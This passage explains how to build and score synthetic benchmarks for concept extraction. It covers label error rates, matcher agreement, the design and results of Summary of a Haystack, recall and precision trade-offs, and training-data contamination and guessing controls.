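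### How many labels to check

Suppose a reader checks *n* randomly chosen labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Labels checked, no errors | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
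| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the builder checks 150 labels and finds no errors, they can be reasonably confident that at most 2% of the labels are wrong. One error in 150 raises the bound to about 3%, and three errors raise it to about 5%.

The bound applies to the corpus as a whole. If the 150 labels are spread equally over short, medium and long documents, each length has only 50 labels and a bound of 5.8%. An omission rate that rises with length could easily go unnoticed in such a sample, and would later look like a weakness of the tested model.

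Labels from the same document also provide less information than the formula assumes, because a carelessly written document may contain several errors. It is safer to sample one label per document or, as Aperstein and Apartsin did, to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents. Their 70% confirmation rate has a 95% interval of 66% to 74%.

Checking absences requires a separate and often much larger sample. The 10,000 course reviews and 20 aspects make 200,000 combinations, of which about 20,000 are planted and 180,000 count as absent. If 2% of the absences were wrong, the corpus would contain 3,600 unrecorded aspects. A perfect extractor would then have a measured precision of 20,000/23,600, or 85%, even if every planted aspect appeared in its review.

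### Why discarding failures can make the test easier

Builders often discard documents in which the checking model cannot find the planted concept. This removes documents that lack the concept, but also those that express it too subtly for the checker to detect.

Suppose 100 letters all mention staff pay, 70 of them plainly and 30 indirectly. The checker recognises all the plain letters but only 12 of the indirect ones, so the builder keeps 82. A tested model that finds the concept in all 70 plain letters and 15 of the indirect ones has a true recall of 85%. On the remaining letters, its recall is higher:

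- If it finds half of the 12 remaining indirect letters, it scores 76/82, or 93%.
- If it resembles the checker and finds all 12, it scores 100%.

The second case is more likely when both models come from the same developer.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between documents of different lengths. In the tests on real student feedback, GPT-4.1 mini accepted 61% of the correct labels in reviews with one aspect and 74% in those with four or more, which were longer. Among the one-aspect reviews, it accepted 50% of the correct labels in those with at most 20 words and 56% in those with more than 40. A filter based on these judgments would remove a larger share of the short documents than of the long ones, and the short ones that remained would probably be unusually explicit.

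A higher score after filtering is therefore ambiguous. Aperstein and Apartsin trained a small model to detect the aspects. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.276 on all the test reviews and 0.307 on those whose labels had passed the check. They attribute the gain to more accurate labels, but the remaining reviews may also have been easier to read.

The exact-word test from Monfared and colleagues is an even stricter filter, because it rejects a sentence that changes a word from singular to plural. They describe their synthetic reviews as cleaner and more literal than real ones, which often express opinions through sarcasm, idioms and vague references. The generator may be mainly responsible, but a filter like this would also remove some of the indirect wording the generator produced.

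A builder can have a person read each document that fails the check instead of discarding it. The document stays if the concept is there, and if it is missing, the builder can correct the answer key and keep the document as an example without the concept, though this changes the planned prevalence. For a corpus of 1,000 documents with an 8% failure rate, that means reading 80 documents, plus a random sample of those that passed. A builder who does discard documents can show how much the filter affected the results by reporting how many were lost at each length and prevalence, and by scoring the tested models with and without them.

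## Scoring extracted concepts against the planted ones

Even when every planted label is true, a method's score depends on decisions about which wordings mean the same thing. RIKER, the test built from templates, largely avoids these decisions because a database query returns a number or a name. Clio's developers avoided them by giving it the planted categories and having it assign clusters to them. A method that must find the concepts itself returns a list in its own words, and a matcher has to compare that list with the answer key.

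### Rewording, merging, splitting and broadening

Suppose the planted concept is "staff should get extra pay for Sunday work". A model may notice the idea and still return something different from the key:

| Difference | What the model returns | Difficulty for the matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Librarians deserve a weekend bonus" | It has no words in common with the planted concept |
| Merging | "Weekday workers need Sundays, but pay the staff extra" | One extracted concept covers two planted ones |
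| Splitting | "A higher hourly rate on Sundays" and "A bonus for giving up weekends" | Two extracted concepts cover one planted one |
| Broadening | "Concern for library staff" | It could also refer to safety, holidays or respect |

A good matcher should accept the reworded concept. The other cases depend on the scoring rules. Suppose the letters contain three planted concepts (staff pay, weekday workers and cost), and the model finds everything else exactly:

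- **Merging.** The model returns two concepts. Coverage is 2/3 if each extracted concept can match only one planted concept, and 3/3 if it can match several.
- **Splitting.** The model returns four concepts. Coverage is 3/3, but precision is 3/4 if the second version of staff pay counts as an error and 4/4 if it doesn't.
- **Broadening.** Coverage is 2/3 if the matcher rejects the broad concept, 3/3 if it accepts it, and 2.5/3 if it gives half credit.

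The right rule depends on what the list is for. A librarian who wants to count the letters about staff pay can't use the merged concept, because it also covers letters that mention only weekday jobs. The merged concept may be good enough for someone who wants a quick overview.

These differences also occur with real text. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a study of qualitative research on software engineering, experts found a model's themes strong overall but sometimes fragmented, and suggested merging those that overlapped. *Position* (2025), a paper on using language models to find themes in clinical transcripts, points out that one model theme may correspond to several human themes, while other human themes have no counterpart. It proposes maximum-weight bipartite matching, which pairs the two lists so that each theme is used at most once and the total similarity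 is as high as possible. Suppose a program gives these similarities between two planted concepts and two extracted ones:

| Planted concept | "Fair pay for staff" | "A Sunday bonus" |
|---|---|---|
| Staff should get extra pay for Sunday work | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The town should treat library staff fairly | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A program that starts with the most similar pair matches extra pay with "Fair pay for staff" (0.9). This leaves fair treatment with "A Sunday bonus" (0.2), for a total similarity of 1.1. The best overall matching pairs extra pay with the bonus (0.8) and fair treatment with fair pay (0.7), for a total of 1.5. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.6, coverage is 1/2 with the first approach and 2/2 with the second. With either approach, a merged concept counts as a match for only one of the planted concepts it covers.

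### How Summary of a Haystack plants its insights

A benchmark by Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, tests whether a model can both list the planted concepts and identify the documents that contain them. The benchmark, SummHay for short, has ten collections called haystacks, five of conversations and five of news articles. Each typically has 100 documents, and the average haystack has 93,000 tokens. The researchers built each one in four steps:

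1. They chose a topic, such as three students preparing for an exam, and had a language model propose subtopics, such as managing stress. Subtopics must not overlap, and each must be broad enough for at least three distinct insights.
2. The model wrote the insights for each subtopic. An insight is a specific statement that includes a number, a date or a name. One example is that a student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning.
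3. For each document, a program picked a random set of insights from different subtopics, and a model wrote about 750 words that had to include them all. Every insight occurs in at least five documents.
4. A model turned each subtopic into a question, such as "What do the students discuss regarding stress management?"

A haystack has 62 insights on average. If each one occurs in at least five of 100 documents, there are at least 310 placements, or about three per document. Each insight therefore often appears in only 5% to 7% of the documents, but it can take up a good part of those documents.

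The researchers checked the two kinds of haystack differently. For the news articles, GPT-4o removed overlapping subtopics and duplicate insights. It then sorted all the insights into subtopics again, and the researchers dropped any that it put in a different subtopic from before. After a model wrote an article, GPT-4o checked it for missing planted insights and for other insights on the list that weren't meant to be in it. The model revised the article up to five times to fix these faults. The researchers inspected the remaining discrepancies and found mainly paraphrases and partial details.

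For the conversations, the researchers checked by hand that the subtopics were distinct. GPT-3.5 then wrote each conversation one chapter at a time, with one insight per chapter, and GPT-4o checked that the chapter conveyed it. GPT-3.5 had up to ten attempts per chapter, but fewer than 1% of chapters needed five. GPT-4o's check is good at catching omissions but could miss a second insight in the same chapter. Neither the manual check nor GPT-4o's looks for ideas that are not on any list.

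GPT-4o also took the test and scored the answers, so its own checks may have made the test easier for it.

### Coverage, citation and joint scores

The tested model receives a haystack and one of the questions. It has to answer in bullet points and cite the documents that support each one. The prompt also gives the number of bullets to write, which equals the number of planted insights for that subtopic. The answer gets three scores:

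- **Coverage.** Each planted insight scores 100 if a bullet covers it fully, 50 if a bullet covers it partially and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the average over all the planted insights.
- **Citation.** For each covered insight, precision P is the share of the bullet's citations that are correct, and recall R is the share of the correct documents that the bullet cites. These combine into F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The citation score is the average F1 over the covered insights.
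- **Joint score.** Each insight's coverage is multiplied by its F1, with 0 for insights the answer doesn't cover. The joint score is the average over all the planted insights.

Laban and colleagues illustrate this with three insights about exam stress:

| Planted insight | Correct documents | Documents cited | Coverage | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of study (the Pomodoro technique) | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 100 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0.29 |
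| Use the Calm app for 15 minutes each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 4/5 | 4/6 | 0.73 |
| Do 10 minutes of deep breathing before bed | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | None | 0 | – | – | – |

The scores are:

- Coverage = (100 + 50 + 0)/3 = 50
- Citation = (29 + 73)/2 = 51
- Joint = (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0)/3 ≈ 22

The joint score is lower than 50 × 0.51 = 25.5 because the fully covered insight has the worse citations. The second insight gets half credit because the bullet mentions Calm but not the 15 minutes each morning. A coverage score of 50 can therefore come from finding half of the insights precisely or all of them vaguely.

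The answer's third bullet, about a structured schedule for study and breaks, matches none of the insights. It doesn't directly lower any score, but it uses up one of the three bullets.

SummHay's coverage score doesn't penalise merging insights into one bullet. In another published example, Claude 3 Opus covered all five insights about stress in four bullets, one of which mentions both deep breathing and Calm, and scored 90 for coverage. Those two insights share the bullet's citations, so the citation score can't show which document the model cited for which insight.

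### The 2024 results and later ones

Laban and colleagues tested some models both on the full haystack and on about 15,000 tokens of documents selected with the answer key. The second condition shows how well a model does when someone has already found the relevant documents.

| | Full haystack: coverage | Citation | Joint | Relevant documents: coverage | Citation | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
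| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 76.6 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
| People | – | – | – | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

On the full haystack, the models were much better at listing insights than at citing their sources. Claude 3 Opus had the highest coverage of the three, but its joint score was less than half of Gemini's because its citations were poor.

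The human estimate comes from two annotators who wrote ten summaries, with up to two hours for each. They saw only the relevant documents because reading a whole haystack would have taken too long. Their joint score of 56.1 was 11.5 points above the best model's because of their citations. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both had higher coverage than the annotators. The researchers warn that people could score higher with more time.

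The order of the documents also affected the joint score:

| | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

The researchers conclude that models attend more to the beginning or end of a long text. But sorting also puts the relevant documents next to each other, which may help wherever they appear in the text. Placing the same group in the middle would separate the two effects. Either way, a tester who uses a single order could mistake an effect of position for a difference between models, so it is safer to shuffle the documents and average over several runs.

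These results are for models from 2024. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) used a shorter version of SummHay, with about 20 documents per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a joint score of 31.2, o3 30.7 and GPT-4o 23.9. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on the shorter version than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro did on the full haystack, so the two versions probably differ in more than length.

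Researchers still use the SummHay questions, mainly to study conversations in which the user reveals a request bit by bit. In *MT-OSC* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B had a joint score of 0.13 (13 on the 100-point scale) in this setting. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues gave all 92 questions to five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting up the request affected summarisation the least of the six tasks they tested. Neither study measures how far models have improved on the original task. On a different test, in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o overall, and reasoning models did better on completeness. The 2024 gap between models and people is therefore weak evidence about current systems.

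### How well automatic matchers agree with people

Two of the SummHay researchers and two professional annotators independently judged the coverage of 240 insights in 35 summaries to test how consistently people apply the SummHay rules. The average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.77. When they agreed that a summary covered an insight, they chose the same bullet 95% of the time. People therefore disagree somewhat even about insights that contain a specific number or name, and would probably disagree more about an idea such as fair treatment of staff.

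Laban and colleagues then compared several models with human judgments of 200 summaries:

| Matcher | Correlation with human coverage scores | Cost of scoring 200 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.75 | $15.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | $6.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | $23.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | $1.30 |

The human annotation cost $325. The researchers chose GPT-4o, whose scores correlated with people's scores almost as well as people's scores correlated with each other. GPT-4o overestimated coverage by about six points on average. Correlation does not reveal this kind of error, since a matcher that added ten points to every human score would still correlate perfectly with the human scores.

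Francis and colleagues compared a wider range of matchers for their survey data. They paired 121 true insights with 1,288 that models had extracted, which gave 9,378 pairs, and judged by hand that 1,254 of these (13%) were matches. They then tested 17 matchers of four types:

- **Edit distance** counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other.
- **Keyword measures** count shared words and phrases.
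- **Embedding measures** compare the embeddings of the two texts.
- **Language models** judge whether the two texts mean the same thing.

GPT-4 agreed best with the human judgments, with an F1 of 0.81. Edit distance and keywords did poorly because they miss matches that use different vocabulary. The researchers chose the best cut-off for each matcher on the same pairs they used to score it, so the scores may be slightly higher than on new pairs. They recommend matching by hand when a result needs high confidence.

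An F1 of 0.81 leaves many errors. If precision and recall were both 0.81, GPT-4 would find about 1,016 of the 1,254 matches, miss 238, and wrongly accept 238 of the 8,124 other pairs. Its false-acceptance rate would be only about 3% per pair, but scoring a list requires many comparisons. If a method misses a planted concept and returns ten others, and the errors are independent, the matcher has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26% chance of wrongly accepting at least one of them. With 50 other concepts, the chance is 78%. Errors are more likely for concepts that are close in meaning, so the actual chance depends on the list.

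LLooM's matcher, GPT-3.5, was the weakest in the SummHay comparison above, though the tasks differ. The hand check that found its average error of 0.07 covered only four runs per method, all from the Wikipedia and Congressional bills tests. On the political paragraphs, it had to distinguish closely related concepts such as "taxes" and "fiscal policy", so its error there may have been larger.

### When two methods differ by a few points

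The effect of matcher errors on a comparison depends on whether they are random or consistently favour one method. Suppose the errors in the LLooM tests were random, independent and normally distributed. A mean absolute error of 0.07 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 for a single run. The effect on a comparison between two methods would be:

| Runs per method | Standard deviation of the difference | Difference that matcher error alone could plausibly produce (95%) |
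|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

With ten runs per method, LLooM's lead of 0.18 over GPT-4 Turbo on the bills is too large to be random matcher error, but their difference of 0.01 on Wikipedia doesn't establish which is better. With one run each, even a lead of 0.18 could be random matcher error.

More runs do not help if the matcher is more generous to one method than to another, and a mean absolute error cannot reveal this because it ignores the direction of each error. The SummHay data include the direction. On the full haystack, GPT-4o as matcher gave these coverage scores:

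| | Automatic coverage | Average overestimate in the hand-checked summaries | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.3 | 9.2 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.4 | 5.1 | 54.3 |

After the correction, Haiku's 2.9-point lead over Flash becomes a 1.2-point deficit. The correction is uncertain because the 200 hand-checked summaries are spread over all the models and several conditions. It shows that a three-point lead is too small to rank the two models, but it doesn't prove that Flash was better.

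Laban and colleagues found no sign that matchers favour models from their own developer. GPT-4o overestimated the coverage of its own summaries by 9.7 points, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro overestimated the coverage of those summaries by slightly more. GPT-4o's summaries were still overestimated more than most, but simple favouritism is not the main explanation, and using a matcher from another company would not have solved the problem.

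Larger reversals between human and model judgements are possible. *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* (2026) compared ways of assigning themes to climate advertisements and social media posts. Human judges found that assigning themes directly was more accurate than summarising the texts first (0.67 against 0.45), but a language model acting as judge gave the higher score to summarising first (0.60 against 0.46). The model judged whether a theme suited a text rather than whether two concepts were equivalent, but a matcher could be similarly biased towards one method's style.

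A second matcher can reveal some of this uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.5-9B score the same predictions of future research topics. For two versions of a GPT-4.1 forecaster, Qwen gave coverage scores of 0.27 and 0.25, while GPT-4.1 mini gave 0.25 and 0.22. For a forecaster based on Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen gave the lower score, 0.13 against 0.15. Both matchers ranked the three forecasters in the same order, but changing the matcher moved the scores by 0.02 or 0.03. Agreement between matchers doesn't prove they are accurate, because both can make the same mistake.

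A tester can measure the bias by having someone match a random sample of outputs from each method by hand, without knowing which method produced them. Reporting the matcher's average error for each method, with its sign, shows whether it is biased towards one method. If two methods' scores remain close, matching all of their outputs by hand is often practical; SummHay's annotators, for example, took about four minutes per summary.

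### Correct findings that nobody planted

Even a perfect matcher has nothing in the answer key to compare with an unplanted concept, such as a complaint about parking that the generator added to several letters. Test builders treat such findings in different ways:

- In the MIMDE survey test, any extracted insight without a match counts as a false positive.
- SummHay ignores bullets that match nothing.
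- *DRBench* (2025), which plants insights in a fictional company's emails, chats and reports, also ignores unmatched findings when it measures recall. Its developers argue that whether such a finding is useful is subjective and hard to judge automatically.

A model may extract concepts that match none of the planted ones. Counting these as errors penalizes the model for noticing real concepts that weren't planted, while ignoring them lets it invent concepts freely. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) offers a third option in its benchmark, OpenHypBench, where the data are tables and the task is to discover what influences an outcome, such as whether a customer makes a purchase. The evaluator has the hidden program that generated the data, so it can change a variable and check whether the outcome changes as the model proposed. A proposal that holds but matches nothing planted counts towards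 precision but not recall.

The same rule would work for text. Suppose a builder plants ten concepts and a method returns 14:

| Extracted concepts | Number |
|---|---|
| Match different planted concepts | 7 |
| Repeat one of those seven | 2 |
| Occur in the documents but were not planted | 3 |
| Do not occur in the documents | 2 |

After removing the two repeats, 12 distinct concepts remain. If only planted concepts count as correct, precision is 7/12, or 58%. If any concept that occurs in the documents counts, precision is 10/12, or 83%. Recall is 7/10 either way. Reporting both precision figures shows how much of the apparent error comes from gaps in the answer key.

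Recall should include the extra findings only if the builder also adds them to the key, because otherwise a method could recover 11 concepts out of ten. The builder then needs to rescore every method against the longer key. The builder should also check every method's unmatched findings, since checking only one method's would bias the key in its favour.

Someone has to read the documents to check a finding, because text has no equivalent of changing a variable and rerunning the program. Asking the model to cite documents or quote sentences makes this much quicker. But a true finding can still be useless. Laban and colleagues noticed that some low-scoring summaries presented a very general remark as an insight, such as "all the participants are polite to each other". A model could raise its precision by adding such remarks. The rule therefore needs a second requirement, for example that a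 finding be as specific as the planted concepts and occur in a minimum number of documents.

*DRBench* tries to measure irrelevant findings by planting distractors, which are plausible statements that don't help answer the question. It reports the share that the model left out. The basic version of its agent avoided 96% of the distractors but found only 13% of the relevant insights. An empty report would avoid all the distractors, so this measure cannot replace precision.

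### Why recall alone rewards long lists

A model can raise its recall by guessing, because adding concepts to its list never lowers recall. Suppose a builder plants 40 political concepts, all among 200 that anyone might expect in a text about politics. A model that lists 100 of the 200 at random, without reading the text, will include 20 of the planted ones on average, for a recall of 50% but a precision of only 20%. A longer list also gives the matcher more chances to accept a wrong match.

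The choice of measure can change which model looks best. On the human survey answers in the MIMDE test, Cohere's Command R+ had higher recall than GPT-4 (0.80 against 0.64) but lower precision (0.64 against 0.85).

Testers can also control the length of the lists, and each way of doing so has a drawback:

- **Telling the model how many concepts to return**, as SummHay does. This gives away information that someone analysing real documents would not have.
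- **Scoring only the beginning of the list.** *DRBench* scores as many findings as there are planted insights, plus five. Its developers introduced the limit because an agent could otherwise reach full recall by copying the source files into its report. The score then depends on the order of the list, so the prompt should ask for the most important findings first.
- **Drawing random samples of equal size from each list**, as *Searching for What Matters* does for up to 25 proposals per task. This is fair to methods that don't rank their findings, but gives no credit to those that do.

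Equal-sized samples can reverse a ranking. Suppose the builder plants 40 concepts, method A returns 100 concepts and method B returns 40, with no repeats:

| | Concepts returned | Planted concepts found | Recall | Precision | Expected recall in a random sample of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100 | 36 | 90% | 36% | 36% |
| Method B | 40 | 30 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Method A has the higher recall on the complete lists, but a random 40 of its 100 concepts would include 14.4 planted ones on average (36 × 40/100). Method A may still be the better choice for a researcher willing to read 100 suggestions to avoid missing a rare idea. Reporting recall at several list lengths, such as 10, 20, 40 and 100, lets readers choose the length that suits their purpose.

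## How far new documents protect against contamination

Every score described so far assumes that the model found its concepts in the documents, but it could instead have learned the answers during training. Researchers often write new documents to rule this out. If they make the corpus after a model's training has ended, the training data cannot have included these texts with these labels, so the model cannot have memorised which letters mention staff pay.

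This guarantee covers only direct overlap. The model may have trained on paraphrases of the same content, or the concepts may be predictable from the subject. A model trained later may have trained on the corpus itself. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for bibliographic tasks, describes the usual defence of synthetic text as "weaker than it looks" and claims "only what timing buys".

Direct overlap is still worth removing. *SHELF* notes that accuracy was up to eight points lower on GSM1k, a new set of mathematics problems, than on the older set it was built to match.

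New documents protect against contamination only if the pairing of text and label is new, and recombining old text may not achieve this. When Granese and colleagues built documents from BBC articles, each sentence kept its article's topic as its label. A model that had memorised the articles with their topics could label the sentences from memory.

### Leakage after release

The guarantee doesn't extend to models trained after the corpus becomes available. Paulheim (2025), in *Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs, and LLMs*, lists three ways in which a benchmark can reach a model:

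- A developer trains the model on a published copy.
- The model finds a published copy through a web search while it is answering.
- The model's provider trains on the inputs that researchers submit during a test.

Web search can expose the answers even to a model trained before the corpus existed, so testers should turn search off. Submitting a test can also leak the documents before anyone publishes them.

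Some tests have become less reliable over time. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying documents. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% on it without any documents. The model may have been trained on the questions or learned the same facts elsewhere.

Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *REPLIQA*, tried to delay leakage by releasing their test in stages. They hired a company whose writers invented 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each on 17 topics, such as a story about hackers attacking the fictional Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions per document. The researchers divided the documents into five batches with the same mix of topics, released the first in June 2024, and scheduled the others for every two months from December 2024 to June 2025. They thought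 the first batch might have leaked even before its release, because they had already sent it to commercial models for their own experiments.

Monteiro and colleagues recommend testing on the latest batch, or on the first and the latest together. Since the batches are alike, a much higher score on the first would suggest that it had leaked. But on that schedule every batch has been public since June 2025, so a model trained on later data may have seen any of them. More batches would also be expensive, because the workers received a total of 620 rupees (about $7) for each document, far more than Aperstein and Apartsin spent generating their whole corpus of short reviews.

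Paulheim proposes making a new test for each evaluation, a method called GET (generate, evaluate, trash). It is designed for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field that record, for example, that a Margherita is a kind of pizza. A language model, which must not be one of those being tested, writes several new ontologies with roughly the same number of classes and properties as an existing one. Researchers may publish the new ontologies afterwards so that others can check the results, but nobody should test with them again.

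In a trial, models had to work out which classes belong under which others in two well-known ontologies, on pizza and wine, and in three generated versions of each. Llama 70B beat Mistral Large on both originals, with F1 scores of 0.76 against 0.60 and 0.51 against 0.30, but Mistral Large had the higher average on the generated versions. Paulheim suggests that Llama 70B may have relied more on memorisation. This is weak evidence, because Mistral Large did better on only three of the six generated ontologies. Llama 70B's scores on the three wine versions ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, so ranking two models this way would take many more versions.

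Templates make test documents much easier to regenerate. The documents in *Prompt Design at Scale* describe an invented universe of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program draws all the names and attributes from random tables, and a number called the seed determines every draw. The same seed reproduces every file exactly, and a different one should produce a different universe. A tester could publish the program with an old seed and keep the current seed private until the test is over.

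| Remedy | Cost of another test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | High, because people write every document | The writers' instructions and the topics |
| Generate, evaluate, discard | Low, apart from checking the new labels | The generator and its prompt |
| New random seed | Almost nothing | The templates |

*FictionalQA* (2025) mentions private test sets as another remedy. Researchers can use these only by submitting a model to an evaluation server. This is harder with commercial models that run only on their provider's computers, because the test documents then have to leave the evaluation server.

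### Training texts with the same meaning

A later model can learn whatever stays the same between versions of a test, even if it never sees the new version. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied a form of this problem that they call soft contamination, in which a model trains on semantic duplicates of test problems. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test problem but shares its core, so a model that learns to solve one can solve the other.

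They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose data anyone can inspect, for duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP:

1. They computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text.
2. For each test problem, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets.
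3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the key insight. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the candidates it had accepted.

Researchers found at least one duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. Developers' usual filters, which mostly look for shared strings of text, missed nearly all of them, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%.

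Spiesberger and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. But false positives could inflate the rates, since one wrongly accepted candidate is enough to count a problem as duplicated. In a hand check, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. The second judge should have removed many of these errors, but even at an error rate of 0.5%, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 39% chance of being wrongly counted as duplicated if the errors were independent. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the candidates were duplicates.

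To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, in half. They trained Olmo 3 on inexact duplicates of one half, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as after training on exact copies. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates hardly changed accuracy.

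Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, did not help and sometimes lowered scores. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on the other half of MBPP by seven points, but they also raised it from 55% to 67% on a different programming test, so the model may have improved at programming in general.

The researchers also tried a more realistic amount of contamination. If 40% of the 0.1% of training texts most similar to a given problem are duplicates of it, then 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate that problem (0.4 × 0.001). They therefore trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 problems was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean examples. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the model got worse after training on clean examples. Duplicates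 made up 5% of the training examples, which may be more than a real training set contains.

These findings apply only partly to concept extraction. A programming problem has the same solution wherever it appears, but a model trained on other letters about library pay must still identify which letters in this corpus mention it. Training on semantic duplicates of the documents should therefore do little to help a model assign concepts to them.

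The list of concepts is more exposed to contamination. Lam and colleagues published their 40 political concepts, so a model trained on their paper could score well on new paragraphs about the same concepts by repeating the list. It is therefore safer to choose new concepts as well when regenerating a corpus.

A model could also learn the habits of a particular generator and prompt, such as placing one planted sentence among general remarks. The gains on the other half of MuSR suggest this is possible, although none of these experiments involved extraction. Comparing the first and latest RepLiQA batches might not reveal such learning, because training on the first could raise both scores. A builder could check for it by training a small model on one corpus, then testing it on a second corpus made the same way and a third made differently. If the model improved only on the second corpus, it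 would probably have learned those habits.

### Guessing without the documents

A model can also guess some concepts from the subject alone, such as "healthcare" in a corpus about politics. Participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), a study of how researchers might use models to find themes in qualitative data, had a similar worry that models might produce themes from their training data instead of the dataset.

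A control run without the documents measures how well the model can score from what it already knows. The tester gives the model the same subject, asks for the same number of concepts, and scores the list with the same matcher. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) makes this control a requirement for a good test of long documents. Models should be able to do the task with a short text but not with no text.

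Monteiro and colleagues ran this control on RepLiQA and on TriviaQA, an older set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Models recalled almost as much on TriviaQA without the articles, but did poorly on RepLiQA without its documents. The result for *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, was between these two. Average accuracy fell from 0.73 with the documents to 0.31 without them. Without the documents, models could still answer questions about well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria, but not about details such as how many obstacles a document listed.

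A builder can use this contrast deliberately by planting obvious and arbitrary concepts at the same prevalence. In letters about politics, "healthcare costs too much" is obvious, while "polling stations should lend reading glasses" is arbitrary. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Concepts | Recall without documents | Recall with documents | Found among those it could not guess |
|---|---|---|---|
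| Obvious | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Arbitrary | 0% | 75% | 75% |

The model appears to be 15 points better at finding obvious concepts. But it can guess 60% of them, so it needs the documents only for the other 40%. It found 30 of those 40 percentage points, or 75%, the same as for the arbitrary concepts. If R is the recall with documents and G the recall without them, the adjusted figure is

(R − G)/(1 − G)

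This formula assumes that a model given the documents still returns every concept it could have guessed without them, which may not be true. A model may guess less when it has something to read. It may also find a concept in the text that it could have guessed. The control run shows which concepts a model can guess without the documents, but not which ones it guessed when it had them.

Planting concepts at random gives a more direct measure of guessing. Suppose a builder lists 80 equally obvious political concepts, plants a random 40 in the documents and keeps the other 40 as decoys. A guess is then as likely to be a decoy as a planted concept. A model that returns 32 planted concepts and 4 decoys is mostly drawing on the documents, while one that returns 20 of each is probably guessing. Someone has to check that the documents do not accidentally express any decoys.

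*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) also compares results when a model receives only the relevant evidence. For a planted concept, that evidence is the sentences that express it. If the model still misses the concept, the cause is probably unclear wording or a wrong label rather than the document's length.

Testers should run the control separately for each model, because some guess much more than others. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models to label claims about news events as real, fake or ambiguous, using only evidence from at least three days before the event. The correct label was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims, because the evidence was insufficient. Qwen3-32B labelled 83% of the claims correctly. Llama-3.3-70B labelled only 24% correctly, often giving a definite verdict that the evidence could not support.

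### Gibberish words and fictional names

Another way to prevent guessing is to write about things that are absent from every model's training data. In *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?*, Mai, Chu and Paulheim (2024) replaced the vocabulary of three fields (sweets, football and music) with gibberish. They took terms and definitions from WordNet, a dictionary that also records which things are kinds of other things, and always replaced a given term with the same invented word. A macaron, "a sweet meringue-based confection", became a twiglomptoroa, "a becsverdecoroa meringue-based becsverdecoroal". A reader can still work out from this definition that a twiglomptoroa is a kind of becsverdecoroal.

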